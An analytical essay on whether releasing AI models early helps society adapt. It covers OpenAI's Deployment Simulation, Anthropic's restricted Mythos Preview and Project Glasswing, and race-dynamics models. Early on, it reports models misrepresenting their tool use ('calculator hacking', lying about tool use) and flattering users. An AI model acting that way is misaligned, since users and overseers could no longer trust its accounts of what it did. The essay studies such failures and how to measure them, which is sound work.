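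OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. It recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before release, but made those for earlier models afterwards. The median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

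The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in error rates 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting the direction is easier than estimating the rate itself. A developer using the simulation would still be wrong about one time in twelve, and might expect a fault to become rarer when it was about to become more common. Even so, for the behaviours whose rates changed most, OpenAI found the method substantially better than its existing tests.

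OpenAI also found that the simulation would have exposed "calculator hacking" before release. In this behaviour, a model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was the most common misaligned behaviour in these models, and the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

Deployment Simulation depends on earlier releases, because a company that had never let people use its models would have no conversations to replay, and recent conversations work best. Supporters of iterative deployment can therefore fairly say that each release helps to make the next one safer. But the method also weakens the case for releasing a new model quickly. If OpenAI can learn about common faults by replaying conversations people had with the old model, it loses less information by holding the new one back for a few more months.

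Developers may not need their own users' conversations to make these predictions. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. This is still informative, so outside auditors could make rough predictions without access to a company's private records.

OpenAI has extended the method to agents, using 120,000 sessions in which its employees worked with GPT-5.4. To predict how GPT-5.5 would behave, OpenAI had another model imitate the files, websites and other tools, so nothing the agent did could affect a live system. OpenAI knew before the release that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The approach seems well suited to agents that could be dangerous to test on real systems. However, a simulated system may lack a weakness that a persistent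 agent would find in the real one.

The method has other limits. Users may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one, so old conversations can't fully predict new misuse. OpenAI also replays only one answer at a time. A replay might have shown that the GPT-4o update flattered users, if anyone had checked for flattery, but it would not have shown how weeks of flattery affected them.

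The simulation also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week. A public release could therefore reveal rare failures that no affordable test would find, but only by letting them happen to people.

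## Whether society adapts in time

OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update within days because it controlled the model. Schools, courts, legislatures and volunteer programmers work more slowly, and the case for iterative deployment depends partly on how they adapt. Altman said in April 2026 that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so people have now had four years to adjust to it.

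The evidence is best in four domains: political disinformation, schoolwork, emotional reliance on chatbots, and cyber security. In each, it matters both when people responded and why. If schools and governments act only after the public has used a technology, OpenAI has a strong reason to release early. But if a good warning is enough to make them act, a developer could give them the same time to prepare without releasing the model.

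### Political disinformation

OpenAI had worried about machine-written propaganda since GPT-2, but most people first encountered generative AI in the second half of 2022, through public image generators and then ChatGPT. Forecasts for the 2024 elections were bleak. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

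The first scare came that month, two days before the New Hampshire primary, when thousands of voters received a phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice and urging them not to vote. Eighteen days after the call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. On 16 February, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to help detect and label deceptive election content.

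The elections went better than forecast. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main election periods. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, examined 78 election deepfakes and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

The mild outcome is weak evidence that society adapted, because we would expect it if the rules and labels worked, but also if AI fakes were never going to matter much. Kapoor and Narayanan favour the second explanation, because people mostly accept misinformation that fits what they already believe, and plenty of it can be made with ordinary editing software.

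Warnings seem to have been enough to produce the companies' pledge. The FCC needed an incident, but one campaign of phone calls was enough. It could have made the same ruling even if voters had never used a voice generator.

Later research suggests that these preparations missed the danger of persuasive chatbots. In December 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a *Nature* paper the same month, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These people had agreed to take part, and a campaign would find it harder to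 get voters to talk to its chatbot. Still, the defences of 2024, such as labels on fake pictures, would be little use against a persuasive conversation.

### Schoolwork

Few teachers planned for machine-written homework until their pupils had ChatGPT, although researchers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block in May.

The first technical defence was a classifier that OpenAI published on 31 January 2023 to help people recognise AI-written text, and withdrew that July because of its low accuracy. By OpenAI's own figures, it caught 26 per cent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. If 20 essays in a class of 100 were machine-written, it would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the other 80. Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors from other companies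 on English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays.

In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, the share of undergraduates who used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025. Schools and universities moved from bans towards rules about acceptable use, and some redesigned their assessments.

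Whether students learn less with AI seems to depend on the tool. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse when they later sat an exam alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time.

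This is the best case for learning through exposure. Teachers responded because their own students were using the technology, and researchers needed real students to find out which tools helped. Mistakes are also easiest to correct in this domain, since a school that chooses a bad policy one year can change it the next. The response is still incomplete after four years, because students can still use ordinary chatbots to write their essays even though a good AI tutor exists.

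### Emotional reliance

OpenAI knew about this risk before most of the public did, and warned in its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o that people might come to rely on the model emotionally. Other companies were already selling chatbots as companions. The warning led to little visible change, and the main responses came after families sued.

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI. The next month OpenAI introduced parental controls. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be under 18.

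States followed quickly. New York's law on AI companions took effect that November, and California's took effect in January 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch. California's law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million active users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07 per cent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures do not show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in distress anyway and some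 may have got help from it.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced bad answers in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. This estimate rates the model's answers on the company's own scale and doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm. It is also too early to tell whether the state laws have reduced harm. Age estimation will miss some teenagers and restrict some adults.

Exposure clearly caused this response, since the developer's own written warning had not. But companies and legislators acted mainly because teenagers had died, rather than because they had gradually become familiar with chatbots. An early warning might have worked if it had included numbers. OpenAI could have measured emotional reliance and published the results well before October 2025, when it already had hundreds of millions of users.

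### The adaptation buffer

Cyber security is different because developers deliberately tried to give defenders time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains the idea behind this most clearly. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the same problem as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which is that a dangerous ability soon becomes cheap to reproduce. Keeping it from criminals forever would require increasingly invasive controls that worked less and less well.

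In 2025, Toner proposed using the "adaptation buffer" instead. This is the period between the first frontier model with a dangerous ability and the wide availability of that ability, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. In cyber security, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, and companies could build the newest models into defensive software. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop treatments that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

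Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability for a limited time, or researchers can do so by forecasting it earlier. Toner thought this early forecasting had already happened with known pathogens, because companies' tests showed that models would soon be able to help novices make them.

The buffer therefore starts when defenders know what is coming, which can be before any release. Publicly releasing a model with weak safeguards would end it. Like the earlier argument for societal adaptation, this favours warnings and restricted releases over immediate public release.

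Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might prove very hard to reform. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several threats arrive within a few years. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

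### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the aim was to give defenders "a durable advantage".

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

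In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

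By October Anthropic had publicly released strong successors, but they blocked most cyber work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for vetted users: one for defensive work, one for authorised attack testing, and one for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this last group, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

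Anthropic tested the access levels with ten simulated cyber operations, each run five times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that the safeguards stopped ordinary users at the first prompt every time. Defensive users succeeded in 4 of the 50 runs and attack testers in 34, about the same rate as with no safeguards. A developer can therefore give different people different abilities with the same model. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and ten scenarios are little evidence of how well the vetting would catch someone who patiently posed as a legitimate user.

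OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September, when it released the model but limited access to its strongest cyber features.

### What the defenders repaired

Six weeks after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that people now struggled to check, report and repair flaws as fast as they were found. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to these projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

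Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because software makers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some arrived, but by November the 90-day period explained much less of the gap between findings and fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 37,966 open-source findings, and its public ledger listed 217 of them as fixed, or about 0.6 per cent. That percentage understates the maintainers' performance, because they had not received most of the findings. They had fixed about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,100 unique flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported to them. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September.

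The ledger may also miss some repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the ledger showed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The security expert Bruce Schneier had found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). But even 421 fixes amounted to less than 2 per cent of the findings claimed at the time.

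Many of the findings turned out not to be serious. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL software, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Sorting out such reports takes a volunteer as long as repairing a real flaw would. In June VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic would take about 2.4 years to report its backlog of findings at its initial pace, and the backlog has grown since.

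Companies that own their code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update and credited AI for the volume. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number.

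The totals for Anthropic's partners are larger but less certain. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* put the patches released so far at more than 9,300, or about 7 per cent of the roughly 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found. The percentage is rough because the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, which counted in different ways.

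A patch protects only those who install it. The makers of the Plex media server released fixes in early August, but attackers were still using the flaws in October, according to *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a roundup by the security company Hacktron. The roundup also covers a more worrying case in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites. A researcher had found one of two critical flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and defenders had spent about two months on a co-ordinated response. OpenAI used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan for future emergencies, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Yet Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out on 21 October. Attackers later took control of 24 firewalls, two of them belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

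Most flaws never lead to an attack. Of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing by late September, attackers were known to have used two. This makes the low repair rate less alarming, but attackers may have lacked the tools to exploit the rest. The count doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

Still, a warning was not enough to get this work done. Anthropic's advice to defenders in May included faster patching and multi-factor authentication, and the company admitted that none of it was new. Organisations acted on a large scale once a model identified specific vulnerabilities in their own software. That required giving them access to the model, but not releasing it to the public.

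### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic was alone for only about three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. Willison (2026) pointed out that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was available to anyone. A similar test score doesn't mean that ordinary users could get the same help, since a developer can block dangerous requests. But defenders outside Glasswing could no longer count on Anthropic's restraint to protect them.

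Toner's buffer depends more on when an open model reaches the same level, because users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task on hacking tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 always solved, compared with $12.50 for Claude, which was released five months earlier.

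If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between early August and early November. AISI warned against assuming this, because the April models had made an unusually large jump. Later evidence suggests that the gap has lasted longer. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the Chinese open model Kimi K3 on turning known flaws into working attacks, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. When Hacktron tried to adapt the PHP attack to new targets in the autumn, frontier models succeeded in hours and the open models failed.

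So defenders seem to have had at least half a year before anyone could download an equivalent model. Large companies repaired thousands of flaws in that time, while volunteer projects, which much of the internet depends on, repaired a few hundred. Existing open models offer little resistance to misuse. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested in July, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

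Frontier models also improved during the interval. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test than "The Last Ones", on a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

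Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to interpret this cautiously. The network had no security staff watching it, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a mistake in the router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Many of those organisations are still working through the flaws that April's model found.

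### The EU AI Act

Legislation is slower than any of this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

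Warnings and experience with older technologies such as facial recognition were enough to start this law, but not to get its content right. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of the rules for them after millions of people had begun using ChatGPT. Exposure to ChatGPT therefore improved the law, which supports OpenAI's case, though a detailed briefing on GPT-3 might have had the same effect two years earlier.

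The FCC needed only 18 days to deal with cloned voices because it could apply a statute from 1991. Legislators who can't predict the next capability can still write broad rules and let a regulator apply them. The AI Act does some of this, since the Commission can change the thresholds that identify the riskiest models without a new law.

### Doublings during a delay

A response designed for one model will often have to deal with a much stronger one. To see how much stronger, divide the adaptation lag by the time AI capability takes to double:

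number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

METR measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are closer to every 4 months. If society takes 24 months to respond after the public first encounters models that can do one-hour tasks, models would by then be able to do 11-hour tasks at the slower rate (about 3.4 doublings) and 64-hour tasks at the faster one (6 doublings).

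The table applies the formula to four of the responses above. The lag starts at ChatGPT's launch, except for the FCC ruling, where it starts at the arrival of cheap voice cloning in January 2023. The last column shows what the same lag would mean at the recent pace.

| Response | Lag in months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on cloned voices | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
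| EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| California's law on companion chatbots | 37 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| EU power to fine model developers | 44 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

The doubling time is uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated it at 8 months for cyber tasks in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the projections. A government planning a two-year programme would have expected 3 doublings over that period using the November estimate, and about 5 using the February one.

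However, task length is a weak proxy for harm. It measures how long a skilled person would need for a clearly defined task, and some of the worst harms in these four domains did not require a long task. A cloned voice can do harm with less than a minute of speech, and a chatbot can hurt a lonely teenager through a series of short answers. Political deepfakes became easier to make throughout 2024 but did not do the damage that people expected.

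Longer tasks matter more in hacking, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, but the harm still depends on the defences. Doubling the length of task a model can complete from 10 minutes to 20 may change nothing, while doubling it from 10 hours to 20 may let the model compromise a whole network. Neither increase matters much if security staff notice the intruder in the first hour. The formula is useful for estimating how out of date a defence will be when it is deployed, but checking that the defence still works requires testing it against the current model, with its usual staff on duty.

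## Whether release speeds up the race

Counting the doublings during a delay treats the pace of AI as fixed, but a release may itself quicken the pace by showing rivals what is possible and what customers will pay for. If this effect is large enough, it cancels both companies' claims. Society needs each defence to be ready before the danger it guards against:

margin = date the danger arrives − date the defence is ready

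Suppose that without an early release, a dangerous capability would arrive in January 2032 and the defence a year later. An early release alerts people to the problem and brings the defence forward two years, to January 2031. If it also brings the danger forward by six months, the defence arrives six months before the danger. If it brings the danger forward by two years, the defence is still a year late and the release hasn't helped. The race to the top has a similar problem, because a leading developer that prompts rivals to improve their safeguards may also leave them less time to build any.

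### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

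A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety, but if µ is large, cutting safety gains it little.

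Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of the rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

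*s* = µ / 2*e*

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The result depends on what the teams know. In a race between two teams, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*), so weaker teams take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

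| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them, as most people would expect. Surprisingly, it is least likely when teams don't know their positions in the race. Such a team chooses a middling level of caution, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

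A release that shows rivals how good a model is moves the teams from the fifth column of the table to the sixth. With full enmity, this doesn't change the risk when µ is 1 but raises it from 33 to 42 per cent when µ is 2. With half the enmity and µ at 1, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Whether openness helps depends on how much the companies mind losing to each other. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. That column no longer applies, because companies can now test their own models and those of their rivals.

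The model also gives some support to the idea that a lead lets a team be more careful. One unit of lead equals all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 units ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With half the enmity and the same lead, the chance is 40 per cent. The leader's choice depends on the runner-up's enmity, because the leader has to stay ahead of a rival willing to cut corners to overtake it. A company can be more cautious if its rivals could live with its victory, and the distrust that Zarkesh describes at Anthropic would leave less room for caution if it spread to other companies.

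Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The model unrealistically assumes that there is one finish line, that nobody learns from earlier, weaker systems, and that no government intervenes. These assumptions leave out every benefit that OpenAI and Anthropic claim, so the model can't show that release does more harm than good. It also treats the number of teams and the value of winning as fixed, but ChatGPT seems to have changed both.

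### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, discusses "acceleration risk", the risk that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and commercialisation of GPT-4 would affect concrete indicators of this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

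OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk, and it did not wait the further six months. It published the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, so the extra delay might have slowed the race by a day or by months. Nobody can check the forecasts, because the delay never happened. They are still useful evidence, because the forecasters predicted that waiting would slow the race even though OpenAI chose them and had a commercial interest in hearing that its launch would do no harm.

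OpenAI also found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It listed other causes of acceleration that no developer controls, including government innovation policy and the know-how that scientists share.

OpenAI added that it had learned from recent deployments (presumably including ChatGPT) that quiet publicity has limits, especially when a release gives people new abilities that are easy to use.

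### What ChatGPT did to its rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a low-key "research preview". OpenAI's other customers were already widely using the model behind it, GPT-3.5. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the launch led competitors to try to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and that Google created a "green lane" to release products faster. The study says this looked strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so this was unusually direct criticism from someone with a duty to oversee the company.

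A comparison with GPT-3 suggests what caused the reaction. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Remmelt Ellen quotes journalist Karen Hao's book on how other companies responded to the two releases. After OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its API in 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models. But Google's leaders rejected a proposal from Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. Meta's leaders turned down researchers who wanted to build one. Chinese technology companies treated large models as an addition to their other projects.

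After ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories to build Gemini. Meta committed its full resources, and Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models in earnest. The Chinese funding is consistent with OpenAI's forecast about demand in other countries.

Executives at these companies had known for more than two years what large language models could do. ChatGPT showed them that millions of people wanted one. The comparison is imperfect because the models improved between 2020 and 2022, but GPT-3.5 had been available for months without setting off a code red. In terms of the race model, ChatGPT changed the number of serious teams and the value of winning more than it changed what the teams knew.

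A developer can't easily let the public try a product while hiding from its rivals how much people like it, which is a serious problem for iterative deployment. Because ChatGPT was free, public and easy to use, executives and investors learned from it as well as teachers and officials.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023 it said this was because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei was blunter on a podcast that February. He said the company feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety, and that the decision not to release Claude had been "very commercially expensive".

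The CSET study uses this decision as an example of a costly signal, an action that is convincing because it is costly to the sender. CSET distinguishes several kinds of cost, including sunk costs, which the sender accepts at the start, and instalment costs, which come later. It counts the revenue Anthropic would miss as an instalment cost, and thinks this made the company's commitment to safety more credible. It sees the purpose of the decision as promoting shared expectations about responsible release.

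Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is good evidence that the company was sincere, but it did not hold back its competitors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, at most about nine months after Anthropic finished training Claude, and Anthropic was deploying Claude by March 2023. Even if releasing Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT did, waiting delayed that rush by at most about nine months.

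The signal may also have reached too few people. A company that quietly holds back a product does little to change what its competitors expect of one another. Rivals may hear about the product anyway. One forum commenter suggested that people at OpenAI had seen or heard about Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response, but gave this only about a 30 per cent chance. If so, holding Claude back did not prevent the effect that Anthropic feared.

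### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Many people who followed Anthropic believed it had promised not to push the frontier forward. This became a public dispute in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. A forum commenter who discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would train frontier models but release only second-best ones.

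An Anthropic employee disagreed in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release. He said that senior staff had only shared general thoughts about strategy, such as thinking carefully about when to release, and that an honest miscommunication had spread by word of mouth. Another participant said he had talked to more people about it and would bet against that explanation. Others doubted that any commercial laboratory would keep such a promise for long, even a sincere one.

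A commenter on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* thought that Anthropic had actually said something closer to staying "on" the frontier than behind it. He added that Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier. It did better than GPT-4 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but was roughly level on other tests with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

Anthropic's published statements don't contain the promise, and outsiders can't determine what Amodei said in private. But several well-informed people believed Anthropic had made it, which helped the company win support from people worried about AI. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by publishing a clear policy in 2022. Any promise would have had little effect on the race after March 2024, because rivals respond to what a company sells and how it advertises.

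Ellen lists other occasions when Anthropic moved first. In July 2023 it offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT could. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen accepts that none of these was a major advance and that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI. He objects to the direction of these releases, because safety researchers a decade earlier would have warned against connecting agents to the internet.

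### How long a lead lasts

The idea of using a lead to gain time is older than Anthropic. Hao reports that in 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. The people who had planned to use the lead for safety did not control how the company used it. According to Ellen, Amodei had not intended the release and felt that Altman had misled him.

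Anthropic's founders do control their company, but recent leads have been short. Mythos Preview led for only about three weeks before OpenAI released a model about as good at hacking. In the race model, a company with such a small lead over a hostile rival would take very few precautions. Anthropic took many, such as restricting access to Mythos Preview, so either the companies are less hostile than in the race model's worst case or they care about safety for reasons the race model leaves out.

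Three weeks is also too short for OpenAI to have built its model in response. The model must have been nearly finished, which points to a common cause, such as both companies using similar methods and amounts of computing power. A company can still change its launch date in three weeks. *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative* considers whether OpenAI would shorten the main training, the later fine-tuning, the safety testing or the product work if a competitor made it launch three months earlier. OpenAI needs a better model than its rival's, so it is unlikely to shorten either kind of training, which leaves testing and product work. The early damage would probably be small, but a company that gets used to short tests with harmless models may keep them short with dangerous ones.

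Outsiders can see when companies launch their models but not when they had planned to, so they can't tell whether a company hurried a launch to match Anthropic or had always scheduled it for that week. Internal schedules would show the difference, particularly if they recorded how many days of safety testing the company had planned and how many it carried out.

Restricting access to a model doesn't entirely remove the pressure on rivals. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview even though it did not plan to release the model publicly. Defenders could learn from the card what was coming, which is when Toner's adaptation buffer begins, but every rival could also learn what was now possible. Still, ChatGPT's history suggests that a document describing a model provokes rivals less than a product with millions of users, so a restricted release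 with a full system card may be a good compromise.

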